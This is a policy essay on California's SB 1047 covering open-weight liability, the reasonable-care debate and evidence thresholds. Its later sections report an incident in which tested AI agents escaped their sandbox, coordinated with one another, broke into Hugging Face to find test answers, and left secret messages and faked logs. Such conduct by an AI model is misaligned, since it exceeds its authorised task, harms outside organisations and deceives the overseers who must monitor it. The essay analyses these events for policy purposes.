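A founder who relied on Llama could accept that SB 1047 did not regulate her company and still oppose the bill. If Meta's lawyers thought liability for other people's use of its future models was too risky, Meta might have kept those models private or released weaker ones. The founder would then have had to pay for access to a closed model, on terms its owner could change.

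Ball saw this danger in February but overstated it. He wrote that the release rules made it "impossible" to open-source a covered model that lacked a safety certificate, and quoted clauses about preventing people from using the model, or a derivative, to cause critical harm. His quotation left out the introductory words, which required only "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to that end. The draft did not quite require developers to prevent all misuse of a model they had given away, which no developer can do.

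Still, it is hard to say what a reasonable safeguard would be for open weights. A company that sells access to a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and ban customers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can only do the first of these, and others can quickly undo it. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this could hardly argue in court that training its model to refuse was a reasonable safeguard.

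In practice, the decision to release a model would have depended on what it could do with its safeguards removed. A developer could publish a model that gave a would-be attacker little help beyond what was already available, keeping the test results in case problems arose later, but probably could not publish one that gave a lot of help. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a broadly supportive analysis of an earlier version, acknowledged that the bill amounted to a ban on open-sourcing models with hazardous capabilities. It called this a reasonable trade-off if legislators set the threshold for "hazardous" correctly.

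Most models would have fallen between these two cases, where the objection is strongest. A test can miss an ability that someone later brings out through fine-tuning, and a company cannot undo a release. A cautious company might therefore have held back models that were safe. Startups and universities would have borne most of that loss, while the company could still have sold access to the model.

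According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that the bill encouraged developers to deal with risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. He pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and to the amendments that limited some duties to models under the developer's control. These were real concessions, but they helped people who downloaded models much more than companies deciding whether to publish them.

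Mowshowitz replied that a developer who did most of the work on a model should bear the consequences when someone else altered it slightly. He thought anyone who disagreed was really saying that developers of open models should never be responsible for anything. He also complained that open models already had a special exemption from the shutdown duty, even though they were dangerous partly because they could not be shut down. His argument is persuasive for a model that a developer knows to be dangerous, but it does not show that companies would have judged the uncertain cases well.

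Calvin noted that a developer would have been liable only if its model caused or materially enabled the harm. If someone built a dangerous model from the developer's weights but could just as easily have built one from scratch, the original developer would not have been liable. This would have protected developers whose models were merely useful, though after a disaster they might have had to prove in court that their models had not materially enabled it.

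### Why the cost of training mattered

How much startups could have lost depended partly on how good open models could get without being covered by the bill. Models that cost less than $100 million in computing to train would have been exempt, and they would have improved as chips got cheaper and training methods got better. A startup satisfied with one of these models had little to fear. The possible loss was the difference in quality between the best open model below the threshold and the best one that would have been released without the bill.

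That difference depended on how fast spending at the frontier was rising. If the largest training runs had cost $100 million in 2024 and the figure had tripled every year, they would have cost $2.7 billion by 2027. A model just under the floor would then have used less than 4 percent of the leaders' budget. It might have been good enough for many products, but it would probably have been well behind the best models, and anyone who wanted to give away a model close to the best would have had to comply. If spending had stayed at about $100 million instead, developers could have kept strong open models under the floor without much trouble. In that case the bill would have placed little burden on startups, but it also wouldn't have protected the public much.

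Mowshowitz had no doubt that the biggest models would soon use far more than $100 million of computing power, and he took this as evidence that the bill would apply only to a handful of large companies. He was right, but rising costs also helped the other side's argument. Those few companies would have been the only possible source of the strongest free models, so startups would have been more likely to depend on a regulated company, even if the bill did not regulate them directly.

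Rising costs would also have made free models rarer even without a law. A company may give away a model that cost $100 million to weaken its competitors or attract engineers, but it has more reason to charge for one that cost $2 billion. To show that SB 1047 would have taken free models away from startups, opponents needed evidence that Meta or another company would otherwise have published models above the floor for years, and that these models would have been safe enough to publish but not clearly safe enough to satisfy the company's lawyers. Supporters needed to show that there would be few such models. Tests of open models with their safeguards removed would have helped to settle this, as would a clear statement from Meta of which models it would and would not release under the bill.

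## Whether the bill created new liability

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue a careless developer before its model had hurt anyone, which an ordinary negligence claim does not allow. It would not have given people injured by an AI system a new right to sue its developer. Supporters who said the bill clarified an existing duty were mostly right about how careful a developer had to be, but opponents were right that it created a new kind of liability in terms of who could sue and when.

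### What an injured person could already claim

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed as existing law the Civil Code rule that Californians are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. To win a negligence case, an injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by being less careful than a sensible person would have been, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury did real damage. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a textbook example in which a driver speeds through a stop sign at night with the headlights off. Anyone the driver hits will probably win their case, but nobody has a claim if the road is empty.

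An AI developer could contest most of these steps. If a criminal had used its model, the developer could argue that it had no duty to prevent someone else's crime, or that the crime was the real cause of the injury. These arguments are weaker when the developer should have foreseen the crime. A company that had tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks would therefore have been in a worse position than one that had not, which discourages testing. SB 1047 would have reduced this problem by requiring every covered developer to test.

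The injured person could also have argued that the model was a defective product. California courts hold manufacturers strictly liable for defects, so the plaintiff would not have had to prove carelessness. But it was unclear in 2024 whether a court would treat downloadable weights as a product, or removable safeguards as a defect.

Dean Ball said on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2024 that people struggle to sue software companies for negligence even when a bug costs them money, partly because licences waive liability. He thought courts might have come to treat AI the same way. But he said SB 1047 "makes it a certainty" that developers would be liable for carelessness, and he accused Senator Wiener of misrepresenting this by describing the bill's liability as far narrower than existing law.

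Ball was right that nobody knew how courts would treat AI developers. But his comparison works best for a customer who accepted a licence and lost money. Someone who fell ill from poisoned water would not have accepted a licence, and courts compensate physical injuries much more readily than financial losses.

The bill made liability more certain only in suits brought by the state. According to a summary of an early version on the legal commentary site JD Supra, the attorney general would have exclusive authority to enforce the bill. The enrolled text let whistleblowers ask a court for protection but otherwise left private individuals' existing rights unchanged.

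The bill could still have helped injured people indirectly. California's Evidence Code presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. An injured person could have argued that SB 1047 was such a law, and the developer would then have had to show it had acted reasonably. Wiener evidently expected private suits of some kind, because the March version required the proposed Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions for cases in which individuals sued over a model's hazardous capability.

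### From a sworn certificate to reasonable care

If a laboratory had tested a new model and found that it occasionally gave useful help with attacks on industrial equipment, its obligations would have depended on the version of the bill.

Under the bill as it stood in February and March, a developer could avoid most duties by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the developer had to allow a margin for safety and consider what outside experts might get the model to do by modifying it. The laboratory could hardly have signed that certification. It could still have released the model, but only with the full set of safeguards and only if no unreasonable risk remained.

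Because developers would have sworn to the certificate under penalty of perjury, critics warned that a wrong forecast could send someone to prison. The March version dealt with honest mistakes separately. A developer that had erred in good faith was in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. This protection was narrow, since many errors would have come to light only after those 30 days. Missing the deadline would have broken the bill's safety rules, but it would not in itself have been perjury. On 16 April the California Legislature replaced the safety determination with a "limited duty exemption" and kept the penalty of perjury for annual certificates.

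Brookings rejected the critics' warning because perjury requires a knowing lie, but it reported a more reasonable worry that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the charge. In August the legislature replaced the perjury penalty with civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings thought this might make little difference because perjury convictions are rare.

The bill held developers without a certificate to a standard of "reasonable assurance", and from June it held every covered developer to it. Under the version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer's plan had to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have needed good grounds for confidence about the outcome. Researchers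 at Caltech who opposed the bill called this confidence "virtually impossible", but the bill explicitly did not require certainty.

The August standard of reasonable care, which replaced reasonable assurance, concerned the developer's conduct instead. A developer might run more tests, train the model to refuse, or withhold the weights. It met the standard if it did as much as a sensible developer would have done, even if the model later contributed to a disaster. Brookings thought reasonable assurance had probably been stricter, and that the change would bring "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

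The final bill still had one clause based on the risk itself, with no mention of the developer's care. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under a literal reading, a developer that tested diligently but missed a danger would have violated the clause. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, but a short addition to the clause would have made this clear.

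The August amendments also changed the attorney general's remedies. Before then, the state could ask a court to order a developer to delete a model's weights only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The amendments moved that condition from injunctions to the large fines. Brookings was therefore wrong to write that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The amendments also based the large fines on the cost of computing alone, rather than on all the developer's spending on the model except labour.

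### The exchange between Ball and Mowshowitz

Mowshowitz criticised Ball's first article on SB 1047 in February 2024, and Ball replied in Hyperdimensional the week after the article appeared. Much of what they argued about had been removed from the bill by the time the legislature voted.

Mowshowitz and Ball first debated which models the bill covered. Mowshowitz wrote that no open model came close to OpenAI's best, and Ball answered that open models would soon match GPT-4. Ball's prediction was correct, but his argument depended on the bill's clause on similar models, which the legislature removed in June.

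Ball had also claimed that the bill imposed the precautionary principle by making developers rule out harm before they could start training. Mowshowitz replied that a developer who could not show in advance that a model was safe could certify it after training. Ball then quoted the draft, which required such a developer to secure the model, build a way to shut it down, follow all the official guidance and meet six more requirements before training. Mowshowitz was right that a developer could start training without a certificate, but it had to do a lot of work first, as Ball said. Amendments removed the certificate in June and the duty to follow all guidance by August, but developers still needed a safety plan before training.

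Mowshowitz read the draft as not covering people who modify existing models. Ball found the definition of a modified model ambiguous because it excluded "entirely independently trained" models. Someone who fine-tunes Meta's Llama does the training independently, but the resulting model still depends on Llama. Ball accepted Mowshowitz's reading for the sake of argument and admitted that he should have written that the bill threatened new open-source *foundation* models, the large models that others build on. Later amendments replaced the definition but did not remove his concern about foundation models, because the original developer remained responsible for most altered copies.

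Ball complained that Mowshowitz had left out perjury. He wrote that any developer who wrongly declared a model safe risked four years in jail. He then asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false", which is the right objection to his own warning, because a developer can be wrong without knowing it. The August amendments ended this dispute.

Their other disagreements were about how to interpret the bill rather than how it was worded. Mowshowitz accused Ball of a "maximalist anti-realist reading", in which officials enforce every clause to the letter. Ball said he knew of no other practical way to analyse a new law on a subject with little case law. But he relied on judges' good sense at least once, when he chose not to discuss the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence because he expected a court to narrow it.

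Mowshowitz also found the idea that the bill might end American leadership in AI "laughable", since American companies innovate under much stricter rules in other industries. Ball was less impressed by those industries. He thought regulation did most damage by stopping companies from trying new ideas in the market, and he hoped AI would help revive fields such as construction and manufacturing. Their views on regulation came closest to explaining their disagreement, along with their views on whether AI could cause human extinction, which Ball said he was leaving aside.

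### Would reasonable care have become strict liability?

Ball's main legal worry, which he raised in Hyperdimensional in August, was that the reasonable care standard would become "in essence, strict liability", especially for developers of open models. A good safety plan would not have proved that a developer took reasonable care, because a court could weigh it against other factors.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball described how this might happen and called the possibility "a bomb that's just sitting there". In his scenario, investigators of a cyberattack learn which model the attacker used but not what it contributed. A prosecutor who wants a national reputation brings a novel case. One judge then has to decide what counts as evidence that the model "materially enabled" the attack, and that ruling sets the standard for the whole country.

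Ball's fear is plausible, because people who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was easy to foresee, and jurors would want to know why a company had published something it could never take back. But a jury in a private negligence case would have the same bias without SB 1047, and the damages after a mass-casualty attack could be far larger than the bill's fines. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, replied that in any area that relies on reasonable care, a single big case can settle the law for a long time. The missing evidence in Ball's story would also usually help the developer, since the state has to prove its case.

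Brookings read the final bill almost the opposite way. It argued that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law, so the bill "largely clarifies" what that care involves. The bill would make publishing a dangerous open model riskier only if existing law was more lenient than the bill. Calvin made a similar point on the podcast, adding that a statute would bring the duty directly to executives' attention.

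This argument is persuasive about the standard of care but not about the whole bill. The bill would have required developers to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor and report incidents within 72 hours. Negligence law requires none of these, and a developer could have broken the rules without being careless about safety. Ball imagined state rules under which an auditor had to examine how people used a model. A developer of open models does not have that information, so it might have been unable to get an audit. If the missing audit had neither hurt nor threatened anyone, the state could not have imposed the bill's large fine, but it could have sought an injunction.

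Some people who wanted stricter liability apparently did not think SB 1047 provided it. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, written while the bill still used the "reasonable assurance" standard, argued that nobody yet knew how to build highly reliable frontier systems, so laboratories should pay for catastrophes whether or not the attorney general could prove that their safety plans had fallen short.

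Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had recently worked on safeguards that are hard to remove from a model's weights, which Ball said would make the standard much clearer if they worked. A developer could then show reasonable care by using them, and anyone who spent heavily to break them would be responsible for the result. But Ball worried that the safeguards made models slightly less capable, and he was not confident that they would work well enough.

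### An attack on a water system

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a model that SB 1047 covers, then publishes the weights. Someone downloads them, spends $2,000 on fine-tuning so the model no longer refuses harmful requests, and follows its step-by-step instructions to change the chemical dosing at a city's water plant. The attack puts 200 people in hospital and does $40 million of damage. The attacker is plainly liable but has no money, so the victims and the state consider suing the developer.

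| | Without the bill | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| **An injured resident must prove** | Duty, breach, causation and damage | The same, with the developer's published plan and tests as evidence and perhaps a presumption of negligence |
| **The state must prove** | The elements of some general claim, such as public nuisance | A violation of the bill and, for the large fine, that it caused harm or an imminent threat |

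Without SB 1047, the resident would have to persuade a court that the developer should have foreseen such an attack and that publishing the weights was careless. She might have to sue and demand the developer's records to learn what its tests had found. Causation would be even harder to prove. An open model runs on the attacker's own computer, so the developer has no record of the conversation, and she would depend on what the police recovered. If the attacker could easily have got the same instructions elsewhere, she would probably lose.

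Under the bill, a plaintiff would start with a published safety plan, an audit report from 2026 onward, and any test results the developer had disclosed. These would help her most in proving breach. If the plan didn't address the risk that someone might fine-tune away the model's refusals, her lawyer could compare it with other companies' plans that did. The documents would be much less useful for showing what the attacker had done with the model.

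The state would have to prove that the developer had violated the bill, most likely by failing to take reasonable care over its safeguards. It would first have to address an apparent drafting error that left cheaply fine-tuned copies out of the definition of a derivative. It could argue that the original model had materially enabled the attack, or that the developer's tests should have covered such changes, since the testing rules applied to modifications regardless of cost.

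The attack might not count as a critical harm. The damage is far below $500 million, the bill did not define "mass casualties", and a city's water plant was critical infrastructure only if losing it would have a debilitating effect on health, safety or the economy "in the state". But the state would not have to prove that a critical harm had occurred, only that the developer had been careless about the risk of one and that this carelessness caused the injuries. The fine for a first violation could then reach $15 million. The state could also recover damages, although the final text, unlike earlier versions, did not specify that these were for the people harmed.

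The developer's best defence might be that the instructions were already public, since the bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere as critical harm. But a reader replying to the LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* pointed out that it was not enough for the information to be public somewhere. The exclusion would apply if the attacker could have found the instructions in a manual with a simple web search, but the developer could still be liable if only an experienced engineer would have known which online documents to combine.

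The developer could also argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide favorable to the bill, predicted that judges would ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's act (the "but-for cause" test). This test might have helped a developer whose rival had published an equally capable model, even though the bill's exclusion for public information did not cover information from other covered models.

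If the developer released the same model with a worthless safety plan but nobody attacked anything, the resident would have no negligence claim, with or without SB 1047, because she would have suffered no damage. Under the bill, the attorney general could ask a court to make the developer write a proper plan or stop offering the weights. The court could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded, so this power would be most useful before release. The bill required the developer to publish its plan before training began, which would have given the state time to read it.

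## Whether to legislate before the harm appears

Dean Ball and the bill's supporters disagreed about how much evidence a legislature needs before regulating a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Ball thought policy should respond to known facts, and in August 2024 he did not think the facts justified SB 1047. Supporters thought that by the time the facts were clear it might be too late to act. Two years later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, and both sides could check their arguments against an actual incident.

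### How much evidence was enough

In Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that lawmakers should not rely on anyone's "reckons" about where such an unpredictable technology was heading. He applied this to both sides, naming Tyler Cowen and himself as well as Scott Wiener and Zvi Mowshowitz.

Ball had conceded that dangerous models and a reckless developer might justify such a bill. He did not insist on a catastrophe first, and a good test could reveal the danger without anyone getting hurt. But he never named a test or a result that would convince him, so it is hard to say when his condition has been met.

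Other opponents seemed to want more evidence. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Cowen had taken it as a good sign that leading scientific journals were not publishing models of an AI catastrophe. Such a model might have persuaded Cowen, but it would not have met Ball's standard because it would still have been a forecast.

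Supporters often put their case as a dilemma. Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, and if capabilities jump suddenly, it could become impossible to limit the damage. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, describes this dilemma in a passage quoted in a committee analysis of SB 53 (California Assembly, 2025). Supporters of SB 1047 worried more about waiting, partly because they thought the bill would impose so little burden.

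Rough arithmetic shows how the two sides could disagree about the same evidence. Suppose testing and an audit cost $1.5 million for a $100 million model, about what supporters expected. That would be worth paying if it cut the chance of a $500 million disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. But Ball was mainly worried about open models that companies would withhold and uses that nobody would discover. If those losses came to $100 million per model, the bill would have to cut the chance of disaster by about 20 percentage points to justify them. Nobody had a good estimate of the losses or the risk.

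The supporters' position also had a problem, because reassuring evidence would soon have gone out of date. Even if a model had passed every test in 2024, that would have been weak evidence that a 2026 model was safe.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with parts of both arguments. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

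Legislators who lack evidence of harm can pass a law that helps produce it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described SB 53's transparency rules this way. Ball had also favoured reporting requirements for frontier models, so he was not far from the bill's supporters on this point. But such a law has to cover incidents its drafters did not foresee, and SB 53 seems to have failed to cover one in 2026.

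### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had tried to keep the models off the open internet. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company.

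According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found a message board and used it to coordinate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents also got into accounts on several other online services.

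Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and nobody knows why, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI found out only on 19 July, when agents in a separate test got into its own systems and set off an alarm, and OpenAI went public two days later.

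Other companies had this problem too. Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Meta also disclosed an incident. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. By October, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) had added attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. It also cited a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, although that figure seems to include experiments that went wrong in less serious ways.

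The attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody and the known financial damage was limited, so it was nothing like the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Someone who shares Cowen's view could say that trial and error worked, because Hugging Face stopped the attack and the companies then tightened their safeguards. I have some reservations about that argument because OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening.

 

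In 2024, Ball had imagined a company releasing a dangerous open model, but the agents in this break-in ran on models that OpenAI controlled. The break-in is a harder case for the R Street Institute's view that government should regulate how people use AI, because the harm happened before anyone outside OpenAI could use the unreleased model. MacCarthy and Beier concluded that governments need rules for the development process itself.

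In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander drew a more general lesson about forecasts from sceptics who used to dismiss worries about AI by saying that they depended on "magically" getting billions of dollars of computing power. Companies then got that computing power by ordinary means. This is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast because it sounds strange, but a legislature still needs another way to decide which strange forecasts to believe.

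### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explained why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer has to report the deception only if it happened outside a test designed to elicit it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

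KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive it or attack a real company.

They were less sure about deception, because in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In late August the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The remaining obstacle is showing a risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the actual damage fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. Snow's answer was defensible, but the later findings weaken the case for it.

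An earlier version of SB 53 would probably have covered the break-in. In July 2025 the bill's list of incidents included any loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage, according to the California Assembly, and its deception clause did not mention catastrophic risk. The legislature narrowed both provisions before passing the bill.

A spokesperson for the emergency services office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to collect reports of every security problem at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for ordinary data breaches. But Arnold and Llerena pointed out that under the current wording, a company may have to decide whether an incident signals a catastrophic risk before it has to report it, even though the report is supposed to help the state make that judgment. New York's and Illinois's laws define these incidents the same way.

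The state does get some information about unreleased models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The state might have learned about risky tests from such a summary, but not necessarily about a break-in.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

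Wiener told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have applied to the break-in. He was probably right that OpenAI would have had to report it, but it is much less certain that the bill would have prevented it.

The enrolled bill defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. Two of them fit well, because a model had acted on its own rather than at a user's request, and important technical controls had failed. The models were presumably large and expensive enough to count as covered models.

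OpenAI could have argued that the agents were only trying to get test answers and that Hugging Face was not critical infrastructure. The second argument would not have helped much, because the bill also covered damage of at least $500 million from a model doing what would be a serious crime if a human did it, whatever the target. An incident was reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of such damage, even if the damage never occurred. Hundreds of hacking agents loose on the internet with their filters off seem to meet that test, so a cautious lawyer would have reported the incident.

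Still, this condition resembles the one in SB 53 that gave Arnold and Llerena the most trouble, and an official who read it strictly might have reached the same answer as Snow. SB 1047 had the advantage of not requiring deception or excluding incidents during tests, and it did not explicitly require the increase in risk to be "material".

The bill's 72-hour deadline for telling the attorney general would have made little difference if OpenAI first learned of the incident on 19 July, since it told the public on 21 July. But Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity was enough for a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred, the bill would have required a report weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general could then have asked for OpenAI's full safety plan, or gone to court if the plan was inadequate.

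Audits might have helped, but the first one could have been unfinished in July. OpenAI would have had to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2026, and the state would not have had to issue its rules for auditors until January 2027. (Under the version that the California Assembly analysed in June 2024, audits would not have started until 2028.) An auditor would at least have had a right to see unredacted documents and a duty to assess the company's internal controls. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

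The bill's best-known safety rules would have been less useful here. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", so the state would have had to show that this test was unreasonable. A shutdown switch helps only once someone knows there is a problem. The more promising provision was a general duty, starting before training, to take reasonable care to keep models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. It had no exception for tests, and a court could well have decided that it required better containment.

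If the attorney general could prove that a violation had caused the break-in, the state could probably have sought the large fines, since they applied to theft and property damage well short of a critical harm. A first fine could have reached $50 million for a model that used $500 million of computing power. Nobody can know whether the threat of such a fine would have made OpenAI more careful.

Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, made a more modest claim than Wiener. He said that with SB 1047 in place, California "could have started to work around things like setting up mandatory audits". A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by very roughly two years. Going only by effective dates, the gap between SB 1047 and SB 53 is closer to one year, but SB 53 still has no mandatory audits.

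### What the bill's opponents said afterwards

After the break-in, most members of Congress who had signed the letter to Newsom declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna told Mission Local that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level" and called for an AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident.

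Wiener had answered this argument in 2024, when OpenAI made it. In a reply copied on Longterm Wiki, he agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and noted that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. Two months later Wiener won a seat in Congress. He now supports a strong federal regulator and has pointed to legislation that Khanna proposed, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). But he opposes a broad federal override of state laws.

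OpenAI changed its position more than any other former opponent. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. It wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and to protect them better throughout development. In September, its head of global affairs went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), asking for mandatory national safety rules and saying companies should have to notify organisations that their models break into. This notice requirement would go beyond SB 1047, which required a report to the state but no notice to the victim.

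Lehane also endorsed four California bills and wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. He concluded that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". Supporters of SB 1047 had made a similar argument in 2024, but Lehane did not say that OpenAI had been wrong to oppose the bill.

The break-in does not explain all of this change. OpenAI was already praising state laws on frontier AI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on 15 July, four days before the company discovered what its agents had done. OpenAI may also have a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that stricter rules could give OpenAI a "moat" against smaller rivals,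 though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the smallest companies are exempt from them for now.

Hugging Face, the victim, was more cautious about new laws than OpenAI, whose AI attacked it. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. By September he was saying that existing cyber laws were probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). But hacking laws usually depend on intent, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in, so it is unclear how well they would work in a case like this.

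Some market-oriented think tanks wanted Congress to act. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* called federal involvement overdue and said that doing nothing looked untenable after the Hugging Face attack. The American Enterprise Institute's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* criticised OpenAI for not being more forthcoming about when it learned of the attack.

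Cowen does not seem to have commented on the break-in. In April 2026 he expected AI companies to release models that older security software could not withstand, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026), so the agents' abilities may not have surprised him. In June, before the break-in, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute was still arguing against political control of AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear whether R Street, the Abundance Institute or Andreessen Horowitz has reconsidered its position since the break-in.

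Ball had promised to update his views, and by then he worked for OpenAI. He started on 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), three days before the agents began their attack. He told Axios, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), that his job was to help shape the company's internal governance and its policy on frontier AI. He therefore had a professional interest in how people interpreted the incident, although he wrote about it in his own name.

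Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, said the incident showed that agents can go beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators neither expect nor authorise. He warned against pretending that decentralisation solves every problem, because doing so ignores risks that "should by now be clear and present". This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when he thought the dangers that might justify SB 1047 had not arrived. But he still wanted any collective response to be as narrow and modest as possible, and he did not mention the bill.

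One of Ball's new principles resembles the bill's duty to make a model's actions traceable. He wrote that when an AI system takes a high-stakes action affecting bystanders, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation, with strong protection for privacy.

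## Which arguments changed minds, and why Newsom vetoed

Hardly anyone publicly changed their mind about SB 1047 while it was before the legislature or the governor, though OpenAI had moved towards regulation by 2026. In the two clearest cases, the blogger Scott Alexander came to support the bill after reading a close analysis of its text, and Anthropic moved towards it after Senator Wiener rewrote parts of it. Most other accounts of who persuaded whom, including most explanations of the veto, are inferences.

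Loyalty may be one reason so few people changed sides. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on a Lawfare podcast that the bill had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI-safety community. Switching sides could therefore hurt someone's standing with friends, regardless of what the bill said.

### Scott Alexander and Nathan Robinson

Alexander was sceptical at first, for reasons many progress-oriented commentators would recognise. He joked in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that if California's senate declared the sky blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green. People on Twitter were also telling him that the bill would ban open-source AI. After reading Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis, he decided that the bill was pretty good and had sounded bad because people were misrepresenting it.

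He was persuaded mostly by details. The shutdown duty had worried him until he learned that Wiener's office had confirmed it applied only to a company's own copies. On perjury, he drew on his experience as a doctor who signs medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and does not go to jail when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

He still had several objections. The draft barred developers from beginning training if an unreasonable risk remained, and he did not see how they could know that beforehand. He had also just reviewed a book in which Richard Hanania argues that courts stretched the Civil Rights Act far beyond its original meaning, and he thought officials could do the same to this bill. He supported it anyway and offered to bet that no big AI company would leave California over it and that Meta would not stop releasing open models in the near term. Because of the veto, nobody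 could settle those bets.

Alexander already took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, so Mowshowitz only had to convince him that this bill was sound. Alexander's case is not evidence that the same reading would have persuaded someone who thought the danger was imaginary.

Nathan Robinson did change his mind about AI itself. He is not a progress-oriented commentator; he edits Current Affairs, a socialist magazine that published an article in favour of AI safety legislation. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that he used to dismiss most claims about AI as hype, partly because the people making them had also exaggerated about cryptocurrency. His view changed over a few years as he used the tools. When he prepared for a debate, for example, ChatGPT could play his opponent almost flawlessly. He did not credit any argument about SB 1047. His reason resembles the kind of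 evidence Dean Ball said he was waiting for, although skill at debate is far less dangerous than a weapon.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

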